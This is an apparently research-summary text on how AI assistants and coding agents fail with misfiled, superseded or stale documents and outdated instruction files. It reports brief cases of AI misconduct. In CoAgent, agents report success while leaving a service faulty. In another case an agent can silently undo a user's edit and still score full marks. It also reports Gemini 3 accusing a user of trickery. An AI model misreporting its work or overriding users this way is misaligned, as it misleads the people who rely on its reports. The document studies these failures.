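This result is encouraging, but an assistant at work has a harder job. The auditors were looking for errors, and each wrong-patient copy contained an identifier that didn't match the task. A simple program that compared the identifiers caught all 60. A misfiled note may have no identifier in its text, or the software may omit the identifier when it passes the note to the model.

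False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error of any kind, only a quarter of the best auditor's warnings would be correct.

The auditors sometimes noticed an error without flagging it. Ghafouri examined 40 cases in which an auditor had approved a run. In nine, the auditor's explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

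Without an identifier, a checker has to rely on the medical content. Khan and Siddique (2026), in *SHIFT-M3*, trained a small model to do this for heart recordings (ECGs), each of which came with a detailed interpretation and a short clinical report. The model turns the two texts into vectors, a and b, and scores the conflict between them as

conflict = (1 − cos(a, b)) / 2

The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged 5% of correctly matched pairs. It then caught 97.6% of the cases in which they swapped in another patient's report. The task may have been easier than it would be in a hospital, because GPT-4o wrote the interpretations with access to the clinical reports.

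The model also flagged 87.0% of pairs in which the two texts came from different visits by the same patient. Khan and Siddique count these as false alarms, and the rate was still 77.2% at the strictest threshold they tried. A patient's heart can change between visits, and the text alone doesn't show whether a difference reflects such a change or a different patient. For some purposes the flag would be justified, since an interpretation from one visit doesn't belong with a report from another. The model also missed one swap between patients because both had a normal rhythm with the same kind of extra beats.

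AI software can also introduce identity errors. *One note in three* (2026) lists errors by three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. In one note, a scribe made up a first name for a patient whose name was inaudible in the recording and used it throughout. An assistant that later read the note could not tell from the note alone that the name was invented. In another note, a scribe recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's, but an assistant could have noticed that error because the note contradicted its own history section.

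Record systems can reduce the risk by keeping patients' data separate before a model reads it. *MedBeads* (2026) describes a search that rejects any link from one patient's data to another's unless someone has approved a connection between the two identities. The paper presents complete protection against mixing as a goal that the current version has not yet been shown to meet. Such a system could also still return a note that someone had saved under the wrong patient.

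## A document that has since been superseded

A document can cover the right subject and still mislead because something newer has replaced it. Suppose company A forecast in April that its revenue for the year would be $1.6 billion, then raised the forecast to $1.7 billion in July. If the analyst asks for the forecast and attaches the April document, the company and year both match the request, so comparing the document with the request won't reveal a problem, as it could with company B's spreadsheet. The April document was accurate when company A published it, but it predates the July forecast. The assistant has to learn of the new forecast from somewhere else, such as another document, its training or the user.

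In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often such documents cause errors. (This is not the Ahmed who tested blank and wrong images.) They use the term for cases in which an outdated document makes a model wrong on a question it answers correctly without it. The word "poisoning" comes from attacks that plant false documents, but here the documents are genuine and nobody planted them.

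### The 317 reversals

The researchers collected 317 reversals, or cases in which official advice or rules changed. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped well, and US courts were supposed to defer to federal agencies until the Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024.

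Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents are very short, with a statement of the recommended approach under a header that gives the year. The tests therefore show the effect of one dated claim without the detail of a full guideline.

To count only the errors that the document causes, the researchers first asked each question without it:

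poisoning rate = (right without the document but wrong with the outdated one) / (right without the document)

Suppose a model answers 50 of 80 questions correctly on its own, and the outdated documents make it get 15 of those 50 wrong. The poisoning rate is then 15/50, or 30%. The other 30 questions don't count, because the model already got them wrong. An automatic judge classified each reply by the answer it gave, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 replies.

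### How often outdated documents changed the answer

In the most neutral test, the prompt presented the medical claim as retrieved documentation from a certain year and gave no advice on how to use it. Llama-3.1-8B changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 37%. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

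The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, so the higher rates of old answers partly measure how well the models follow instructions. These rates still matter because a developer who wants answers to come from company files might write a similar instruction. The neutral rates are a better guide to what happens when a user attaches an old file without comment.

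The next table gives the poisoning rates for four models across all subjects. The prompt included the instruction and described the outdated document as the "most current". In a separate test on the two small models, this description made no detectable difference when the instruction was included.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
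| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were not consistently more resistant, and in medicine they did worse than the small ones. Knowing the subject well did not protect a model either. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every subject on its own, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine. It also lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are very small.

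Current documents had the opposite effect. With the same instruction, six open models gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions. The documents corrected 97–100% of the answers that the models had got wrong without them, and made none of the correct answers wrong. Adding a document therefore does no harm in itself. The models' tendency to follow documents causes the errors, but it also lets them account for changes they would otherwise miss.

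### Telling the model when the advice expired

Current and outdated documents recommend different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether a model takes account of time. For 50 reversals with a clear official end date, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers the same. They changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, which fell either before or after the change. The right answer was the old one before the change and the new one afterwards. They scored the difference as

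gap = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has expired)

A model that gives the old answer 90% of the time before the change and 80% afterwards has a gap of 10 percentage points. A model that always gives the same answer, whether old or new, has a gap of 0. The table shows the gap for prompts that gave only the dates of the document and the question, and for prompts that also stated when the advice stopped applying.

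| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly on all 50 items when it had the end date, but on only 6 when it had to rely on the other dates. The researchers conclude that large models can apply an explicit limit but don't reliably infer one from ordinary dates.

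However, if a document is from 2015 and the question is from 2019, a model can't tell whether the advice changed in 2018 or 2021 unless it learned this in training. The low gaps in the first column therefore reflect both missing knowledge and a failure to use it, and the test can't separate the two. With the end date given, the models only had to compare two dates. The large ones did this almost perfectly, but the small ones still failed on most items.

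In another test, the researchers gave the two small models the date of each medical document and the date of the question, and asked them to label the document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 77 of the 87 outdated documents as uncertain or superseded, and only one of the 87 current ones. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all the outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the current ones, a false-alarm rate of 45%. Qwen may have done better simply by flagging documents with older years.

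These doubts had little effect on the answers. When instructed to follow the document, Qwen got 36 of the 49 questions wrong for which it labelled the document uncertain. It had answered all 49 correctly without the document. Llama got 35 of the 53 questions wrong for which it labelled the document superseded. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the same caveat applies as in the MisleadQA test of out-of-scope passages.

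### Following the date through the model

To see how the date affects the answer, the researchers examined the internal states of the two large models. For each model, they chose 20 items on which its preference switched correctly between the two dates. They measured preference as the difference between the model's scores for the old and new answers, before conversion to probabilities. They then ran the prompt with the later date, but replaced the model's internal state at the date's position with the state from the prompt with the earlier date.

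The swap moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Changing the date in the prompt itself had almost the same effect (23.07 and 7.78). As a control, the researchers swapped the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, and the preference moved by no more than 0.04.

This shows that the model's internal representation of the question's date causes the answer to change. But the two prompts differed only in that date, and the researchers made the swap at the first layer, where this is nearly the same as typing the other date, so a complete transfer is unsurprising.

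At about layer 31 of 80 in Llama and layer 55 of 80 in Qwen, the information began to affect the position where the model produces its answer. At first it reached that position mainly through attention.

The attention heads responsible for this effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number passed a threshold. In one Llama layer, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the document task, 36% in date comparisons and 35% in number comparisons. A model that has an end date therefore seems to use a general ability to compare things rather than a special mechanism for old documents. These results come from selected items with two fixed answers, so they may not hold for ordinary replies.

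### Choosing documents by date

Software can also try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. The researchers gave a search system one current and two outdated documents for each question, then re-ranked the results with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 (if the text has explicit wording about replacement)

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question, and recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose an old guideline has a similarity of 0.9 and a recency of 0.2, while its replacement has a similarity of 0.8 and a recency of 0.9. A search by similarity alone would choose the old guideline, but the formula gives the old guideline 0.55 and the replacement 0.85.

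With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, though one of the four differences could easily be due to chance. The rate stayed above 50% in every case. Without dates, the changes ranged from an improvement of 4.0 points to a worsening of 1.1, and none was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. Dates can be wrong by accident, for instance when someone copies an old file and the software records the day of the copy.

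Outdated documents do less harm when the current version is also present and both are dated. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave three models 144 questions about changing facts. Adding outdated web pages to the current evidence lowered accuracy by only 6 to 8 points. Swapping the dates of the current and outdated pages, without changing their content, lowered it by another 7.3 points, so the models were relying partly on the dates.

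Preferring the newest page also has limits. When Hu and colleagues added pages on similar topics that didn't meet the question's requirements, GPT-5.4-mini's loss grew from about 6 points to 15. Many of these pages were newer than the right one. A recent page about a US record, for example, might look like an update to an older page about the world record.

Sometimes the older version is the right one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German case from March 2017 in which a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. The order would be lawful under the current rule, but that rule took effect in August 2017, so the correct answer is that the order was unlawful.

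Their system handles this by storing the period in which each version of a law applied. It extracts the date from the question, discards every version that wasn't in force on that date, and then searches for relevant sections. On 113 questions where an earlier version governed, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time on its own, 64% with web search and 79–81% with this system. Across the three models tested, web search did 20 to 24 points better on recent law than on older law.

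Unlike a publication date, a *validity date* of this kind shows when a document's content applies. If the analyst's software stored the April forecast as valid from April to July, it could leave the document out of a search in August but still use it to answer a question about what company A expected in May. But someone has to record those dates. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its laws, so the researchers had to take them from a private website. The problem takes other forms in programming, where a file may change during a task or a repository may contain outdated instructions.

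### Whether the reply mentions the conflict

The judge used by Ahmed and colleagues recorded only which answer a reply gave, not whether the reply warned the user that the document was out of date. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, did record such warnings but left them out of the main score. They wrote 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh, issued between 1969 and 2025. Customs rules suit the study of outdated documents because an amendment states what it replaces and from what date.

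In 116 of the questions, the prompt contains a confident but wrong statement about the history of the rules. In one example, an order from 2016 replaced a product code, but the prompt includes the claim that a 2015 notification replaced it. When asked whether the replacement was part of the 2015 changes, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" without the official text and "no" when a search had retrieved the 2016 order.

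Three AI judges recorded how nine models responded. The table gives the averages.

| What the prompt contained | Followed the wrong statement | Gave the right answer | Acknowledged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong statement only | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| The wrong statement and clauses found by search | 15% | 50% | about 26% |
| The wrong statement and the right documents in full | 16% | 66% | about 26% |

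When given only the wrong statement, models followed it about nine times as often as they pointed out a conflict. They could check it only against memory, and few people would remember these rules either. Adding the official text greatly reduced the errors, but most replies still didn't mention the discrepancy. In the last row, at least 40% of the replies gave the right answer without acknowledging the conflict, so the user might go on using the wrong passage elsewhere.

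The acknowledgement rate might be lower in ordinary work. Many of these questions ask directly whether the disputed claim is true, which draws attention to it. The wrong statements were also mix-ups that an AI model wrote for the test, whereas a real outdated document would once have been correct.

Sobhani and colleagues correctly conclude that a fluent false statement can override correct evidence in the same prompt, but their main score makes this look more common than it was. No model scored above 27.6% on these questions even with the official text, yet the models followed the wrong statement only 15–16% of the time. When an answer requires a single date, the main score gives no credit if that date is missing or wrong, which probably explains much of the difference.

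A related task measured false alarms by asking the models whether statements about the rules were accurate. The researchers had altered a detail in about half of the statements. Without the official text, the models flagged 79% of the altered statements but also 69% of the accurate ones, so most of their apparent skill was general suspicion. They correctly explained the error in only 19% of the altered statements. With clauses found by search, they flagged 94% of the altered statements and 31% of the accurate ones, and they correctly explained the error in 58% of the altered statements.

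### Why general distrust would do harm

Making assistants rely less on documents in general would prevent some of these errors but cause others, because a document is often newer than the model's training data. Prior and colleagues also wrote 115 questions about German laws that changed after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Such objections had to be in writing and signed until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then.

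Without assistance, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law in 14% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 5%. With the system that selects laws by validity date, both did so in 70–75% of cases. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from memory, so a lawyer who relied on it would usually have received outdated law with no warning.

The other studies support the same conclusion. Without a document, twelve models tested by Ahmed and colleagues correctly answered 88–100% of questions about long-settled medical reversals but only 61–90% of questions about recent ones, although the recent questions may also have been harder. In the customs tests, supplying the right documents corrected 37% of the answers and introduced errors into 5.5%.

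An assistant may even distrust today's date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's early test of Google's model. Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. It refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. An assistant that treated documents this way might reject company A's July forecast as fake.

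Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make a more general argument against any fixed rule, whether it favours the document or the model's memory. If π is the share of documents that are right, the expected score of a fixed rule is

score = π × (score when the document is right) + (1 − π) × (score when it is wrong)

This is a straight line, and the best rule depends on π. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered 56 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document. When instructed to follow the document, it answered 86 correctly with current documents. With outdated documents, it still answered 19 of the 56 correctly, and one can assume that it again missed the 31 it had missed without a document.

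| Share of documents that are current | Right answers if it follows documents | Right answers if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79 | 56 |
| 50% | 53 | 56 |
| 10% | 26 | 56 |

Following documents is better when more than about 55% of them are current. The threshold should be lower in everyday use, because these questions all concern advice that changed, whereas many old documents are still correct.

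A conflict between the document and the model's memory doesn't show which of them is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested a method that gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. When the document was wrong, the average weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or also wrong (0.367), so the size of the disagreement didn't indicate whether the model's memory was correct.

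Their own system estimates how reliable the model's knowledge is on each point and combines this with the user's estimate of π. On their benchmark, it scored 45.3 with one model, while the best existing method scored 29.4. The score is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. The benchmark used altered facts instead of old documents, and the researchers knew the true value of π, which a user seldom does.

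The advantage disappeared on subjects the model had learned little about. On questions about housing law, which the model got wrong 60% of the time by itself, the paper's system scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt with the document scored 11.4. An assistant that has never seen the July forecast is in a similar position, because it has nothing to compare with the April one. The most useful reply might then be to give the April figure with its date, so the analyst can check for a newer one.

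## A file that changed after the agent read it

The April forecast was already out of date when the analyst attached it. A file can also be current when an assistant reads it and go out of date while the assistant is still working. When an agent opens a file, the software copies the text into the agent's context. If someone then edits the file, the copy doesn't change.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains an online shop's code. The agent reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. The threshold then falls to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When the agent later has to say whether an order of 60 ships free, it answers "no", which was correct when it read the file but is now wrong.

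As with the April forecast, nothing in the agent's context reveals the mistake. The agent can discover it only by reading the file again or if the software notifies it of the change. Such changes may be common in programming. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed records of real coding-agent sessions in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* and found that users had changed the code in 59.0% of the sessions. The figure doesn't measure how often the agent had already read the part that changed.

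Another agent can also make the change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two agents at once on a cluster of machines where several services were running a faulty version. One agent had to repair the services, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one of them, which would receive some real traffic at the next release. The second agent checked that service's version before the first had repaired it, so it built the trial copy on the faulty version. The first agent had listed the services before the trial copy existed and didn't repair the copy, but both agents reported success.

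Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because everything each agent read was correct at the time. This may be too generous to the first agent, whose final check listed the trial copy. The agent decided the copy was outside the task, but a more careful agent might have looked into it or mentioned it to someone.

### What counts as stale

Liu and colleagues define a stale observation formally. Let oᵢ be the text that the agent got when it read a file R at step i, and let Cⱼ be its context at a later step j. Then

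stale(oᵢ, j) if oᵢ is in Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get if it read the file again at step j. In the shop, oᵢ contains 100 and readⱼ(R) contains 50.

A stale observation causes a failure only if the agent treats it as current and produces something that contradicts the file. An order of 120 ships free under either threshold, so the old text would do no harm. Correcting a typo in a comment would also make the agent's copy stale, usually with no effect on its work. A system that warned about every stale observation would therefore give many needless warnings.

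### How Concord updates the context

Liu and colleagues built Concord, software that sits between an agent and its files and keeps the two consistent. It works in three steps.

When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which file the text came from, which lines the agent read, where the text sits in the conversation and which version of the file it matches. To identify the version, it computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file's content does. It also keeps a list of the observations from each file, including those held by other agents.

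To detect changes, Concord then compares a file's new hash with the old one whenever a tool writes to it. If the hashes differ, it checks whether the edit overlaps with the lines the agent read. For example, an edit to line 300 doesn't affect an observation of lines 1 to 40.

Finally, Concord deals with the stale text. It can replace the text with the current version, add a warning, leave the text out of later prompts or make the agent read the file again. The version that Liu and colleagues tested chooses according to the size of the change. It replaces the text directly if the old and new passages have the same number of tokens, n, and differ in at most

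max(2, ⌊n/5⌋)

of them. For a passage of 30 tokens, the limit is six. It also replaces the text if the two passages score at least 0.78 on a measure of similarity. After a larger change, it removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

Changing 100 to 50 is a small edit, so Concord would replace the old number with the new one, and the agent would not have to notice the change. But if the agent had already written that an order of 60 doesn't qualify, that statement would remain, because Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text.

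### The 40-task test

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer requires facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and replaced one or more of the relevant sentences with plausible false ones. As soon as an agent read a false sentence, the test software restored the original. The file then supported the right answer, while the agent's context still contained the false sentence.

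In the alert condition, the software added a line to the next tool result saying that the file had been modified, but not how. In the comparison condition, the agent had to compare the old and new versions side by side before answering. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40 and the total tokens used, in thousands.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5: correct | Tokens | GLM 5.2: correct | Tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro: correct | Tokens |
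|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files never changed | 40 | 285 | 40 | 220 | 40 | 411 |
| Files changed, no help | 20 | 590 | 15 | 409 | 24 | 563 |
| Alert | 26 | 610 | 23 | 431 | 31 | 621 |
| Forced comparison | 36 | 1,079 | 31 | 663 | 38 | 903 |
| Concord | 40 | 503 | 40 | 390 | 40 | 525 |

Without help, the three models got about half the answers wrong. Liu and colleagues examined GLM's runs in detail and found that many of its wrong answers repeated the false name, number or year from the replaced sentence.

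The forced comparison prevented most of these errors but used many tokens, partly because GLM had to call the comparison tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the forced comparison. It still used 28–77% more than runs in which the files never changed.

### What happened after an alert

The alert helped each model answer only six to eight more questions correctly. GLM's gain was small because it often did not reread a file after the alert. It reread one in 18 tasks and answered 17 of them correctly, but it answered only six of the other 22 correctly.

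In 14 of those 22 tasks, the alert appeared only when GLM was already trying to answer. In the other eight, GLM had the alert in its context while it was still working but didn't reread the file, and it got six of the eight answers wrong. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an alert helps only if it makes the model reread the file, which it often doesn't.

The results don't show whether GLM failed to connect the alert with the text it had read earlier or treated the change as unimportant. Liu and colleagues also graded only the final answers, so a model that gave the old answer but warned that the file had changed would have scored the same as one that gave the old answer without a warning.

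More informative notices may work better. In CoAgent, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, each notice states what changed and gives its new value. An agent using a cheap DeepSeek model misjudged a notice's relevance in only five of 100 trials. With these notices, the second agent in the two-agent task checked the service again, worked out that only the version was wrong and corrected it with one command. The tasks and models differed from those in the Concord test, so the wording of the notices may not explain the whole difference in results.

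### When the newer version is wrong

Rereading the file solves the problem only if the latest version is right. Tan and colleagues tested a case where it is wrong. While an agent was fixing a bug in a program, their software made a small edit in the user's name that conflicted with the fix. The software made this edit when the agent reached the relevant code, and could repeat it up to twice.

Edits that conflicted with the task lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. The loss ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Edits that didn't conflict changed the average by only 0.1 points in the seven models tested, so the interruption itself was not the cause.

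Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help here either. Of four models, three did slightly worse when a message accompanied the edit than when the software made it silently, and one did better. A message that attributes the edit to the user may also make a model less willing to undo it.

In 63.3% of the failures the researchers examined, the conflicting code was still there at the end. But it isn't obvious that an agent should remove it, since the user appeared to have added it on purpose. A human colleague would probably ask the user. The test scored only whether the final program worked, so an agent that silently reversed the user's edit could get full marks.

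### How far the Concord test can be trusted

The test shows that stale text can cause errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues introduced a change in every task, right after the agent had read the relevant sentence. Their agents could find, search and read files and give answers, but could not run programs. An agent in the online shop might run the checkout code with an order of 60 and discover the new threshold.

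But running code doesn't guarantee recovery. An earlier benchmark, *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave coding agents an outdated version of a function that made a test fail. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered in 28.18% of cases. Agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew what had changed, but they did so in less than 5% of their turns. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

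Another weakness is that HotpotQA is a public dataset from 2018, so the models may have remembered some answers from training. Those answers would always support the restored file, which would raise the scores in the conditions without Concord. A model can't remember a private shop's new shipping threshold, so stale text might do more harm in a case like that, as the wrong passages in MisleadQA did on unfamiliar topics.

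Claude Sonnet 5 gave 20 correct answers without help, but this doesn't show that it noticed 20 changes. It may have remembered some answers or happened to read a file again. The test software also changed any remaining false sentences back before accepting an answer, so in some tasks the agent may never have read a false sentence.

Concord's perfect scores depend on detecting every change. The prototype monitors only one editing tool, so it would miss a change a person made in a separate program. Liu and colleagues note that broader monitoring is possible, but they didn't test it.

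### Labelling old copies

Software often converts office files such as spreadsheets and PDFs into plain text so that an agent can search them, and this copy can become outdated when the original changes. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a hash of the original file with each converted copy. If the file's current hash differs from the stored one, the system labels the copy as stale until it converts the file again.

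If an agent changes cell B12 in a budget spreadsheet, a search may still return the old value for a while, labeled as stale. The system also records which version of a file each edit was based on. If the file has since changed, the system sets the edit aside for the agent or a reviewer to resolve. The labels help when the agent next searches, whereas Concord corrects text already in the context.

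Hua and colleagues found that agents did better with both the originals and the searchable copies than with either alone. On questions about US Treasury bulletins, agents with both were 8.3–12.1 percentage points more accurate than agents with only the originals. On 57 file-editing tasks, letting agents review their changes before submitting them raised scores by 2.5–8.5 points.

These results support the design in general, but they can't show whether agents heed the stale labels, because the labels were active in every condition that included searchable copies. The results with Concord's alerts are a reason to doubt that agents do.

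Labels can also be wrong. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a system that recorded a new version of a file whenever an agent read it, even if the content hadn't changed. One such read made the system mark five earlier tool results as outdated. Comparing hashes of the content, as Concord and StagedWorkspace do, avoids these false alarms.

### What coding tools check

Some coding tools check whether a file has changed when an agent tries to edit it. A code change to the Zed editor, *Fix stale edits*, makes the editor refuse an agent's edit if the file's modification time has changed since the agent last read it. The editor then returns an error message with an instruction to read the file again.

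Claude Code is more permissive. According to Anthropic's tool reference, Claude can usually edit a file that has changed since it was last read if the text it is replacing still matches exactly one place in the file. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that Claude can read it again before making edits that depend on the surrounding text. If the match fails, Claude has to read the file again before editing it. Newer Claude models can often edit or overwrite a file they haven't read in the session.

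The exact match prevents Claude from replacing text that is no longer there, but the new text can still be wrong. Suppose the shop agent read the settings file before the free shipping threshold changed, and now adds "Free shipping from 100" to the home page. The home page hasn't changed, so the edit goes through. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a stricter system that could catch this error. Before accepting an edit, the system checks the versions of all the files the agent has read, not just the one being edited. If it rejects the edit, it returns the current text of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed since the agent read them.

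Even that check runs only when an agent writes something. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports three failures in which one agent read the first version of a support ticket and passed on its decision, while another agent rewrote the ticket. The first agent hadn't changed any data, so the system never checked whether its copy was current. The shop agent's wrong answer about the order of 60 would go undetected in the same way.

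## Outdated instruction files in code repositories

The settings file in the online shop changed while the agent was working. Coding agents also depend on files that may have been out of date for weeks before the session began, including instruction files that people wrote for them.

### How a line goes stale

Many code repositories now include a text file written for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may contain the command for running the tests, a list of the main folders and conventions for new code. Anthropic says that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and can read AGENTS.md instead. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the company's programming agent, Codex, reads AGENTS.md before it does any work. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's website.

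A line in an instruction file goes stale when someone changes the code it describes without updating the line. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Codex's own repository. For 24 days, its AGENTS.md contained an instruction to update a document that someone had already deleted.

Many teams rarely revisit these files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in the company repositories it studied had never changed after they were added. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a common case in which an agent generates the file with a setup command and nobody reviews it afterwards.

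Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked a random sample of 356 public repositories for stale instruction files. They used an existing program that picks out the names of functions, files and other parts of the code that an instruction file mentions. The program counts a name as stale if it was in the code when someone first added the instruction file but no longer is. It found at least one stale name in 82 repositories (23.0%).

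One of the researchers inspected 50 of these possibly stale names and judged 32 to be actually stale. Some of the others were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The program also misses any name that someone added to the instruction file later, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as evidence that the method can work, not as a precise estimate.

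Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, counted only file and folder names across 3,346 projects. They found that 6.8% still listed a path that had existed when someone wrote it down but no longer did. Developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the paths that went stale, usually in the same change that moved the code. The rest had typically been wrong for about two months.

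### Three real stale lines

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested how outdated lines in instruction files affect an agent's work. They found three such lines, one each in the active repositories pyflow, aghub and cog. The pyflow line gives a command for running tests. The aghub line gives a procedure for adding a component, including the folder for the new code. The cog line gives the location of a piece of code. Each line was correct until the code moved, and each remained through between 2 and 13 later edits of its file.

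The researchers prepared 22 bug-fixing tasks for the agent. They ran every task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, and kept everything else the same. They used two models in Claude Code, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each combination five or seven times, for 732 runs in all. The agent's prompt contained only the bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file as usual.

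The table shows how many runs used the old path, meaning that the agent ran, read or wrote something there.

| Subject of the line | Line left stale | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences depended largely on whether the task led the agent to what the line described. Every fix in pyflow needed testing, so agents almost always used the documented command. In aghub, half the bug reports named the faulty function, and the other half mentioned only a general area. Agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs with the vague reports. With the specific ones, Haiku did so in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report gave Sonnet the function's current location.

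None of the cog tasks required the file that the stale line named. The researchers included these tasks to see whether the line would distract an agent that had no use for it, and it didn't. The result doesn't show that the agents recognised the location as out of date.

### A test command that ran no tests

The instruction file in pyflow lists the command "pytest tests/ifds", which uses the program pytest to run the tests in the folder tests/ifds. On 14 July 2026 the tests moved to tests/analysis/ifds, but the command stayed the same.

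In one task, the researchers created a bug by reversing a condition in the code. Sonnet found and fixed it with a search, a read and an edit, then ran the documented command to check the fix. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But Sonnet had passed pytest's output to tail, a program that shows only the last few lines. When programs are joined this way, the system normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. Tail had succeeded, so the whole command counted as a success.

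The output showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet tested the fix properly after two more attempts. With the corrected command, it needed only one attempt.

In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one command using the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code never marked these commands as errors. The first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command.

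The extra work was modest. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort that stood out from ordinary variation, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. Still, the agent loads the file in every session, so the two extra calls could recur each time it runs those tests, whereas correcting the line would take one edit.

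### What a successful fix can hide

Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the stale lines did not measurably reduce their success. In four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced an identical fix in all 15 runs, whichever version of the line it had. Someone who saw only the final code would have had no reason to suspect the instruction file.

Most of these bugs were small, which may be why the failed checks did so little harm. With a harder bug, an agent that mistook an empty test run for a pass might submit a fix that doesn't work.

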